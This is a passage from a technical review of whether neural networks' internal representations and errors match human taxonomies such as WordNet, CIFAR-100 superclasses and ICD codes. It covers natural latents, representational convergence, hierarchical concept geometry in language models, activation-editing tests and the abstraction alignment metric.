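$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda_A)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda_A)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda_A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2)=0$$

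The equation on the left means that once Λ_A is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. The equation on the right, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty, means that either observation is enough to work out Λ_A. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. A thermometer gives the same reading in two distant regions, and apart from the temperature, the molecules in one region give no information about those in the other.

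If Alice's variable Λ_A is a natural latent, and Bob's variable Λ_B also accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, then Λ_A must be a function of Λ_B. Everything the two observations share has to pass through Λ_B, and they share Λ_A, so Λ_B must contain it. No weaker conditions would guarantee this, because Bob could choose *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, and Alice's concept would have to be recoverable from each of them alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion also holds approximately.

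The theorem does not apply to the whale classifier because it requires both parties to make the same predictions about the same observations. Zoologists classify whales partly by their lungs and milk, which the classifier never observes. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that Alice's concept can be computed from Bob's variables. In a neural network, the concept could then be decoded, but a particular decision, such as a diagnosis, might still not depend on it.

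Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. But in *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticised the programme for running no major experiments in the almost two years since its announcement.

Researchers have done far more to test a related idea. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as models become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image-caption pair *i*, they listed the *k* pairs nearest to it in each model's activations, with *k* = 10, and measured the overlap between the two lists:

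$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

If the ten nearest neighbours of a whale photograph and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption share three pairs, the score is 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores.

Similarity scores can also rise with model size by accident. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers and have more layers to compare, which creates more chances for a spurious match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated how much similarity arises by accident by shuffling the captions, and counted only the similarity above that level. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of the overall layout of the activations, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They conclude that models converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall layout.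 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so convergence on the overall layout remains an open question.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 pairs, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be just another vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, and the overlap between image and text models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't explain the drop. When the neighbourhood was set to 1% of the collection instead, agreement between image and text models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds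 of model seem to share broad categories such as cars but arrange the cars differently, with vision models grouping them by pose and language models by car model.

Models could also agree with each other and still differ from people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns (words like "justice"). They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and inner states, social content, and word associations, then checked whether models and people used each kind of answer for the same nouns. The best model correlated with people at about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups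 of people. The models correlated substantially more with each other than with people. They gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions.

When the researchers had models rate words directly on dimensions of this kind, the best model's ratings correlated with people's ratings to within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. This is a problem for checking a model's concepts by asking about them, because a model can apply human categories on request without organising its other answers by them.

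*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that solve grid puzzles. Its 1,600 puzzles illustrate 16 human concepts, such as "Count" and "Above and Below". The models' internal structure reflected the operations needed to solve the puzzles more than it reflected these concepts.

### How well taxonomies describe human categories

Some levels of a human taxonomy are more useful to people than others. Rosch and colleagues (1976) argued that taxonomies of concrete objects generally have one basic level, at which categories carry the most information and differ most from one another. Tversky and Hemenway describe how psychologists find this level from the attributes people list for each category. People list very few for "furniture" or "vehicle" but many more for "chair" or "car", which are at the basic level. Using "furniture" instead of "chair" in an explanation therefore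 lowers the risk of error, but tells the reader much less about the object.

People also consider some members of a category better examples than others. Rosch and Mervis report that people rate typicality reliably, and that the ratings predict their performance on a number of tasks. In ratings collected by Shani and colleagues, a robin is a typical bird and a bat an atypical one. A taxonomy like WordNet can't express degrees of typicality, because a link between two concepts is either present or absent.

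Typicality alone doesn't rule out a tree, though. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) reviews Cobweb, a 1987 model of how people form concepts. Cobweb puts everything in a single tree, but describes each concept with probabilities instead of a strict definition. Suppose its "bird" concept gives a probability of 0.9 to flying and 0.8 to being small. A robin fits with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and an ostrich with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, although both are under "bird".

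Things are harder to fit into a strict tree when their membership in a category is disputed or they belong to more than one. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people treat membership as a matter of degree, so a dress is clearly clothing but a plaster is a doubtful case. Other things, such as stroke, belong equally well under two parent categories.

Rosch also warned against treating these systems as descriptions of how the mind works. She meant her principles to explain how categories form in a culture, not how adults process them. So even a network that reasoned exactly as people do might not follow WordNet.

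Published taxonomies also serve purposes unrelated to explaining models, such as disease statistics. The editors of ICD-11 can arrange the same diseases differently for different users. Similarly, someone explaining a model could keep the familiar concepts and choose the links between them to match the model.

Reusing people's arrangement of concepts also takes more evidence than reusing the concepts alone. To label a feature "whale", a researcher has to show that it responds to whales. If the researcher also says that the model treats whales as aquatic mammals, mammals and vertebrates, each of those three claims needs support. The fact that whales belong to these categories is no evidence that the model treats them that way.

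## Do models represent concepts in human hierarchies?

A claim such as "the model treats whales as mammals" makes sense only if the model represents mammals in some way. Image classifiers usually learn from specific labels, such as "husky", without being told that a husky is a dog or a mammal. Language models are trained on sentences about mammals, but nobody gives them a taxonomy. Researchers have looked inside both kinds of model for general concepts, and for links between concepts that match WordNet or a similar hierarchy.

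### General concepts in image classifiers

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) searched the layers of networks trained on ImageNet for general concepts such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 specific classes, and WordNet links those classes to the more general concepts. For each concept, *HINT* used a saliency map to find the regions of a layer's activation that mattered for it, then trained a linear classifier to tell those regions from the background and from the regions for other concepts. It then gave every neuron a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much difference the neuron makes to the classifier when it is added to random groups of other neurons.

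In a late layer of one network, neuron 445 contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and contributed to "canine" as well. General concepts also became easier to detect in later layers. The F1 score for the "mammal" classifier (1 is perfect detection and 0 is complete failure) rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.66 in a late one.

Nested concepts share photographs, which could explain why neuron 445 looks like a small hierarchy. Every husky is also an example of a canine, a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. A neuron that responded to fur would help to detect all five, even if the network represented no link between them. Some neurons also helped to detect concepts far apart in WordNet. The concepts "bird" and "car" shared several neurons, and the "bird" classifier responded to a car's wheels.

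Some early evidence also suggests that networks use such neurons. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify scenes. They used WordNet to expand the concepts in a labelled set of images from 672 to 1,177 by adding more general ones, so that any pixel marked "cat" also counted as "feline". They then linked neurons in successive layers if the neurons' concepts were related in WordNet, and found that the linked neurons were pivotal for classifying related categories. The networks therefore relied on these neurons, but they may not have relied on the WordNet links between them.

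In both studies, WordNet supplied the concepts to look for. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, instead built a tree from the network and compared it with WordNet afterwards. They drew a graph of the network's neurons, including the output neuron for each class, and connected neurons whose activations correlated at more than 0.3 across test photographs. They turned each neuron's position in the graph into a vector, then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of vectors until they had a single tree. To name a group *C*, they scored how well it matched each WordNet concept *t*:

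$$F(C,t)=\frac{2\,n_{C,t}}{n_C+n_t}$$

where *n* counts the members of the group, of the concept, or of both. For example, if a group has 10 classes, 8 of them mammals, and the data set has 12 mammals in total, its score for "mammal" is 16/22, or 0.73.

Classes that are close in WordNet tended to have similar vectors, and the trees recovered WordNet's links reasonably well for networks that weren't trained on those links. Unsurprisingly, the best trees came from networks with extra outputs trained on the hierarchy's general categories. However, Horta and colleagues removed groups they couldn't match to a WordNet concept. If a network had a group for big grey things in the sea, they would probably have removed it before comparing the tree with WordNet. The method can therefore show that a network's groups overlap with WordNet's, but it isn't designed to report groups that WordNet lacks.

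### Concepts as vectors in a language model

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a hierarchy should look like in the last layer of a language model. This layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as a possible next token. Each token has a fixed list of numbers, its unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of this vector with the model's final activation. Adding a vector *v* to the activation therefore changes the score of a token with unembedding vector *g* by *v* · *g*.

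Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the model's representation, should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. If those odds changed, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific, such as "mammal".

In an invented example with two dimensions, "owl" has the unembedding vector (2, 1), "dog" has (2, −1) and "table" has (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is (2, 0). Adding it raises the scores of "owl" and "dog" by 4 each and leaves the score of "table" unchanged. This makes the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of "owl" against "dog".

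The definition requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues use this shared value to set the vector's length, which lets them subtract one concept from another. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "bird" is (2, 1), the step from "animal" to "bird" is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). Adding this step raises "owl" by 1 and lowers "dog" by 1, so it separates birds from other animals.

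The vector for "animal" and the step to "bird" must be orthogonal, meaning at right angles, with a dot product of zero:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

If they weren't, adding "animal" would also push towards or away from birds in particular, which would contradict the definition. The same argument applies to every parent and child concept.

Whether the prediction holds depends on the coordinates. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out. This doesn't affect the model's output as long as the activations get a compensating transformation. Without whitening, the steps from parent to child were not orthogonal to the parent.

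They tested the theory on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. Words that belong to the concept should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was also close to 0, as predicted. The results for LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta, were similar.

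They also added the step from "plant" to "animal" to the activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the last layer only computes dot products, so the effect is the same in every context and follows directly from the vectors. The result confirms that the vectors fit the theory, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers arrive at "animal" or whether they use a hierarchy to do so.

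### Emotions, random words and high dimensions

A blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objected that the same geometry appears where it shouldn't. It repeated the analysis with emotion words and with random lists such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". In its plots, "joy" words were uncorrelated with "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The random lists were orthogonal too. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in random, untrained unembedding vectors.

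The posts point out that almost all pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is a sum of *n* small products, which are as likely to be negative as positive. They mostly cancel out, so the cosine averages 0 and its typical size is 1/√*n*. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 0.02, and two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

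High dimensions alone can't explain the result for parents and children, though. If a parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, they would be nearly orthogonal, but the vector from parent to child would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random concept, the cosine was indeed far from zero.

The overlap between word lists is a bigger problem, because a parent category includes all of its child's words. For example, a nonsense child category could contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent could add "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors, then the dot product of parent and child is 3 × (1/6) × (1/3) = 1/6, and the dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. Because these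 are equal, the difference between the child and parent vectors is orthogonal to the parent vector, even though the categories are meaningless. Whitening makes this more likely because it brings the word vectors closer to orthogonal.

In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and described the controls in the published version. One control shuffles the unembedding vectors, so "mammal" keeps its list of words but each word gets another word's vector. With the full word lists, parents and steps were still orthogonal after shuffling, which confirms the objection. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to 0.

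Unrelated words should produce a cosine of roughly −0.2, which is about nine times the typical size for random directions. If a parent has twice as many words as its child, the calculation with averages gives −0.24 for these samples. The real vectors pass the test because animal words have something in common, so different samples produce nearly the same vector for "animal".

This control rules out the explanation that the geometry comes only from high dimensions and overlapping lists. It doesn't show that the geometry fits WordNet's categories better than other sensible ones, because it compares them only with nonsense categories. A parent category such as "sea creature", with whales and sharks among its children, might also pass the test.

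The emotion example is weaker than it looked. Park noted that the plot was made without estimating a vector for "joy". Using the post's word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness". The cosine between "sadness" and the step from "joy" to "sadness" was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The theory also doesn't require opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Both are emotions, so their vectors should share a component and be somewhat similar.

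### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

If the geometry is real, the model must have got it from somewhere. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other in text. They measure this for words *i* and *j* with

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what it would be by chance. The value is 0 if the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they co-occur more often.

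On average, *M* falls off exponentially with the number of links *d* between two words in WordNet. For their example, a small taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart use the fitted curve

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Consider the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", where the first two are children of "animal", the other two are children of "plant", and both parents are children of "organism". Bird and fish are two links apart, through "animal", which gives 0.166. Bird and flower are four links apart, which gives 0.014. In terms of the original probabilities, bird and fish appear together about 18% more often than chance, and bird and flower only about 1.4% more often. With the words in the order above, the matrix is

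$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.967&0.166&0.014&0.014\\0.166&1.967&0.014&0.014\\0.014&0.014&1.967&0.166\\0.014&0.014&0.166&1.967\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix determines the four words' vectors in word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors from nearby words. Word2vec builds the vectors' coordinates from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the differences between the vectors.

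| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing, all alike | 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014 = 2.16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals from plants | 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Bird from fish | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Flower from tree | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |

The split between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the splits within each branch. With only two coordinates, word2vec would separate animals from plants but give birds and fish the same vector. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before fine ones in any complete tree with two children per parent, if *M* is positive and decreases with distance.

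To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many WordNet concepts. The third and fourth eigenvalues in the example are equal, so even slight noise in the data could mix their patterns. The researchers therefore compared sets of leading patterns instead of individual ones. The predicted sets matched those of both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the labels.

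They also built vectors from the fitted curve, without a language model, and ran the 70% test from Park and colleagues on them. The steps from parent to child were again nearly orthogonal to the parent. Ordinary word statistics are therefore enough to produce most of this geometry, so it is no evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The model might still use the structure.

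The theory covers word2vec but doesn't show how training a language model would produce the same result, and it leaves out ambiguous words. It also replaces each pair's co-occurrence with the average for all pairs at the same distance in WordNet. Whales and sharks may well appear together more often than other pairs at their distance, and their vectors would then be closer than WordNet implies.

These analyses also give each word a single fixed vector, whereas its activation inside a language model depends on the surrounding text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares the activations of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with their activations in prompts such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by" the word. Across 23 language models, each word's activation shifted in its own direction, and the most common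 direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation.

Words for concrete things shifted in more uniform directions than abstract words, and the pattern of shifts in one model helped predict the shifts in another. Hu and colleagues also found that co-occurrence couldn't fully explain the similarity between models' representations. They used artificial prompts and didn't test hierarchies, but a vector for "animal" that works in one context may fit poorly in another.

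### Changing a concept's parent

Finding a hierarchy in a model's activations doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on it, just as a probe can decode a concept that has no effect on the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models represent hierarchies in their activations and whether the models' decisions depend on them. The hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and the study used only links that the models could identify in multiple-choice questions.

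Their method uses a linear map between two layers to approximate how a model gets from a child, such as "Osaka", to its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards from the parent gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of the children's activations. To decode the parent of a new place, they pick the parent vector that has the largest dot product with the place's activation. They tested this on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used to train the map. For places, they trained it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

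To test whether the model uses the vector, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is part of". At every layer, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and added the vector for "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if "Germany" became more likely than "France". In one trial, an edit made the model identify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. In another, the model still identified LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to change his sport to tennis.

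The table compares the smallest and largest of the four models on the same examples:

| Hierarchy | Llama 3.2 3B: parent decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: parent changed | Qwen3 14B: parent decoded | Qwen3 14B: parent changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

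In the smaller model, most edits worked for everything except research topics, which is good evidence that these vectors affect which parent the model outputs. In Qwen3 14B, the method decoded the parents of organisms 80% of the time but changed the parent the model output only 12% of the time.

An edit can fail because the vector is poor, even if the model does use the parent concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits to people's occupations succeeded 10% of the time with vectors made by averaging the activations of the child concepts, 32% with vectors from a linear classifier, and 65% with vectors from the linear map. Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may represent the relevant information in a form that no linear method captures.

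The vectors were also less general than decoding suggested. A map trained on one hierarchy still decoded many parents correctly in another, but far fewer edits worked, and for some pairs of hierarchies almost none did. The parts of the models' representations that affect their answers seem to be separate for each subject, even though the overall arrangement looks similar across subjects.

The problem with whales in the image classifier also occurred with dolphins in Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the method correctly placed "dolphin" under "cetacea", the group that contains whales and dolphins, but then placed it under "fish" instead of "mammal". An explanation based on WordNet's categories would give "mammal" and leave out the fact that the activation was closer to the vector for "fish".

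Even the successful edits were tested only on prompts that ask for the parent directly. They show that a model uses "soccer player" to answer what Hank Aaron was, but not that it uses "mammal" to answer other questions about a dolphin. A stronger test would change the dolphin's parent from "mammal" to "fish" and then ask the model whether a dolphin has gills. If the answer changed, "because it is a mammal" would be a faithful reason for the original answer.

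## Measuring how well a model's decisions fit a taxonomy

Editing a model's activations to test whether it treats a dolphin as a mammal requires access to those activations and a good concept vector. An easier test uses only the model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to labels it didn't choose. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares these probabilities with a human taxonomy. Its method, also called abstraction alignment, measures how much of the model's uncertainty stays within the taxonomy's groups, without assuming that the model follows the taxonomy.

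The method assumes that models confuse concepts they treat as similar. If a classifier has learned something like the concept "fruit", it should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

### Adding up probabilities

The analyst first matches each possible output of the model to a concept in the taxonomy. This is easy for CIFAR-100, whose classes already have parents. For a language model, the analyst looks up words in WordNet and chooses the right sense by hand if a word has several. The analyst then runs the model on one input and gives each concept the probability of the matching output, or zero if there is none. Finally, starting from the most specific level, the analyst adds each concept's value to its parent's, so "flowers" gets the total for orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

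The main score, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when the analyst moves up a level. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero if one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

$$H=-\sum_k v_k\ln v_k \qquad\qquad M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(H_i^{\text{finer}}-H_i^{\text{coarser}}\big)$$

Here *v*ₖ is the value of concept *k*, and *D* is the set of inputs.

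Boggust and colleagues show three CIFAR-100 photographs for which a classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20 between three classes. To illustrate, suppose the split is exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is then 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for all three photographs. Their matches differ because the classes have different parents:

| Classes | Values of the parents | Entropy of the parents | Match |
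|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | Trees 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark 0.6, whale 0.2, dolphin 0.2 | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Three classes with separate parents, including elephant and mushroom | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the first photograph, the classifier's uncertainty is only about the species of tree. In the last, moving up a level doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. The match for the sea animals depends on which of them is assigned the 0.6. If it were the whale, the parents would have 0.8 and 0.2, and the match would rise to 0.45. A single photograph is therefore weak evidence, and the score is more useful as an average over many.

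A second score, concept co-confusion, measures how often the model hesitates between two particular concepts *a* and *b*:

$$C(a,b)=\frac{1}{|D|\ln 2}\sum_{i\in D}H(v_{ia},v_{ib})$$

Dividing by ln 2, the entropy of an even split, gives a pair with values 0.5 and 0.5 a score of 1. A pair with 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. As written, the formula also gives 0.53 to a pair with 0.4 and 0, so it makes sense only for pairs in which both concepts received some probability. High scores are interesting mainly for concepts far apart in the taxonomy, since a parent and child always share probability.

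The third score, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the taxonomy, *A* and *B*. It is the share of inputs for which the most probable concept in *A* beats the most probable one in *B*:

$$P(A,B)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{k\in A}v_{ik}>\max_{k\in B}v_{ik}\Big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise.

### An image classifier

Boggust and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-100 and used the data set's own classes and superclasses as the taxonomy. The network labelled 67.7% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers counted a decision as fitting the taxonomy if the network was confident in one class, or in one superclass after they added up the probabilities of its classes.

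Nearly half of all decisions fitted the taxonomy, but only 18% of the mistakes did. These figures and the network's accuracy imply that about one in eight of the decisions that fitted was wrong, compared with about half of the others. Part of this gap comes from confidence alone, because a decision with all its probability on one class would fit any taxonomy. Almost a quarter of all decisions, and half of the mistakes, involved at least four separate concepts. Most of the mistakes were therefore not mix-ups between siblings such as oak and maple.

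The fit varied a lot between superclasses. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to the parent "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty, and "trees" also fit well. Each class shares its parent with only 4 of the other 99 classes, so an arbitrary grouping would be unlikely to remove that much. The fit was poor for "vehicles 2", "non-insect invertebrates" and "medium mammals".

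Boggust and colleagues conclude that the network separates images by visual properties such as colour. It confuses an elephant with a mushroom, for example, perhaps because both are grey. This is plausible, but shape or background could also explain the confusion, and they didn't test their explanation by changing the colours. The evidence would be much stronger if they had recoloured the elephant and the probability of "mushroom" had dropped.

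### Language models and medical records

A second case study examined how specific language models' answers are. Each prompt left a blank for a person's occupation, a person's birthplace or a location, as in "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in ___". An existing benchmark supplied one specific answer ("Alberta") and one general answer ("Canada") for each prompt. WordNet let the researchers compare many more answers, including over 1,500 concepts on nine levels for occupations.

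They tested two versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2, all from 2018 or 2019. The table gives the subgraph preferences for two of the five models:

| Model and task | Benchmark's specific answer beats its general one | Any answer at least as specific beats any more general one | Any correct answer beats any incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, occupation | 72% | 82% | 1% |
| BERT-large, location | 42% | 97% | 27% |
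| BERT-large, birthplace | 57% | 99.7% | 26% |
| GPT-2, occupation | 57% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-2, location | 48% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-2, birthplace | 60% | 98% | 20% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the two-answer benchmark had hidden this. That holds for BERT and RoBERTa, but not for GPT-2 on occupations and locations. The scores also depend on how many words are on each side of the comparison, because the highest of many probabilities tends to be larger than the highest of a few. In the last column, a few correct words are compared with every other word in the task's taxonomy, which probably explains some of the very low figures.

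Three language-model specialists also explored the occupation results in an interactive display. One model had labelled the composer Push Button a photographer, which the benchmark would mark as wrong. Summing the model's probabilities through WordNet showed that they were all on kinds of artist. One specialist suggested using these totals to improve answers by having the model give the most specific concept whose probability exceeds a threshold. The model would then have given the correct but vague answer "artist".

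Some misfits may have come from the training text. The model confused "lawyer" with "painter", which surprised the specialists, and gave "professional" some probability on all 4,994 prompts. One specialist suspected that the model had seen many sentences in which another word follows "she is a professional", but nobody checked the training text.

In the third case study, which involved no model, four medical coding experts audited MIMIC-III, a data set of hospital notes that researchers often use to train models to assign disease codes. Two of the experts code notes at medical centres, and the other two oversee the use of the ICD at national health organisations. The taxonomy was the ninth revision, ICD-9, which has 21,116 concepts on seven levels. For each of 3,372 notes, a concept's value was the number of the note's codes that belonged to that concept or its descendants.

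The experts saw from the code totals that heart and hormonal diseases were common and pregnancy codes were rare. The experts on national use worried that a model trained on these notes would do badly in a maternity clinic. They were more troubled by how often "other and unspecified" codes appeared together, such as unspecified anaemias with other metabolic disorders. A coder is supposed to ask the doctor for the missing detail. One expert said, "Our job is to code to the highest level of specificity". A model could learn to code vaguely from these notes and still score well on the data set.

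Co-confusion has a different meaning here because two codes on one note usually mean that the patient has both conditions. The experts, for example, expected to see diabetes alongside high blood pressure. The score therefore measures how often diseases occur together, and is weak evidence that anyone confuses them.

The two studies with experts relied on 30- to 60-minute interviews with seven people in total and didn't compare the method with any other. They show that specialists can find problems this way, but not whether they find more than they would with other methods.

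### Newer models

ResNet20, BERT and GPT-2 are small and old, and no published work appears to apply abstraction alignment to current models. But researchers have used simpler measures to compare newer models' mistakes with taxonomies.

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, tested how well 18 open-weight vision-language models could identify the organisms in 100,000 photographs at ranks from phylum down to species. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum to 12.3% for the scientific name. The researchers scored each wrong answer by counting how many ranks they had to go up from the correct organism to reach a group that also contained the answer. For a photograph of a green treefrog, another treefrog of the same genus scores 1, a toad 3 and a mouse 5.

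When the models got the species wrong, their average scores were between 3.5 and 4.4. A typical wrong answer therefore shared only an order or class with the correct one, which agrees with the finding that ResNet20's mistakes were mostly between different groups in the taxonomy. These averages leave out replies that named no organism in the taxonomy, such as "a small brown bird", which made up between 2.5% and 23.3% of replies across models.

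*Hier-COS* (2025) describes two problems with averages of this kind. A model can improve its average by making more mistakes, as long as the extra ones are mild. For example, ten mistakes that each score 3 have an average of 3, but adding ten that each score 1 lowers the average to 2. The averages also depend on the height and branching of the tree, so scores from different taxonomies aren't comparable.

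In medicine, *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* sorted the mistakes of six models that assign codes from the American version of ICD-10. The models confused codes from different chapters in 26.5% to 28.2% of the mistakes, and sibling codes in only about 9% to 11%. The largest group, about a third of the mistakes, were codes that the models added unnecessarily.

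### Faults in the model, the data or the taxonomy

A misfit can come from the model, the data or the taxonomy. If a classifier confuses sharks with whales, it may have learned a poor concept of each, the photographs may not show the difference, or the taxonomy may separate animals that belong together for the purpose at hand. Abstraction alignment gives the same low score in each case, so finding the cause takes further tests.

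An analyst can test a taxonomy by changing it. If sharks, whales and dolphins go under a new parent, "large sea animals", the match in the earlier example rises from 0.28 to 0.95. Boggust and colleagues recommend this kind of regrouping when only visual similarity matters. But merging groups can never lower the match, and a taxonomy with a single group for everything would get a perfect score. A fair comparison needs groups of the same sizes, and photographs that the analyst didn't use to choose the groups. If the new grouping still fits much better, it describes the model's confusions better, though it may still be the wrong taxonomy for a zoologist.

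Some mismatches reflect flaws in the taxonomy rather than in the model. "Vehicles 2" is an arbitrary half of the vehicles, so even if a classifier has learned the vehicles well, there is no reason for its uncertainty to stay within that half. Outdated names can also cause mismatches. The green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*, and a model trained on older books may give the old name. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also accepted synonyms. They counted "Reptilia" as correct for a lizard, although their taxonomy no longer has a single class for reptiles. This raised the models' overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so most of the errors were real.

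To test the data, a researcher could train the same network on sharper photographs. If it stops confusing sharks with whales, the 32-pixel images were probably the cause. For medical records, experts can check whether the labels follow the coding rules, as they did for MIMIC-III. The experts' complaint about unspecified codes in the labels also applied to the taxonomy, because ICD-9 offered many such codes and WHO made the codes more specific in ICD-10.

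Comparing several models gives only limited evidence about what causes their errors. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation* found that the share of near misses hardly varied between the six models, and attributed these errors to the structure of the code system. But models trained on the same records would also share any faults in those records. The share of chapter confusions was just as stable, so stability alone isn't enough to show that sibling codes in particular are the problem.

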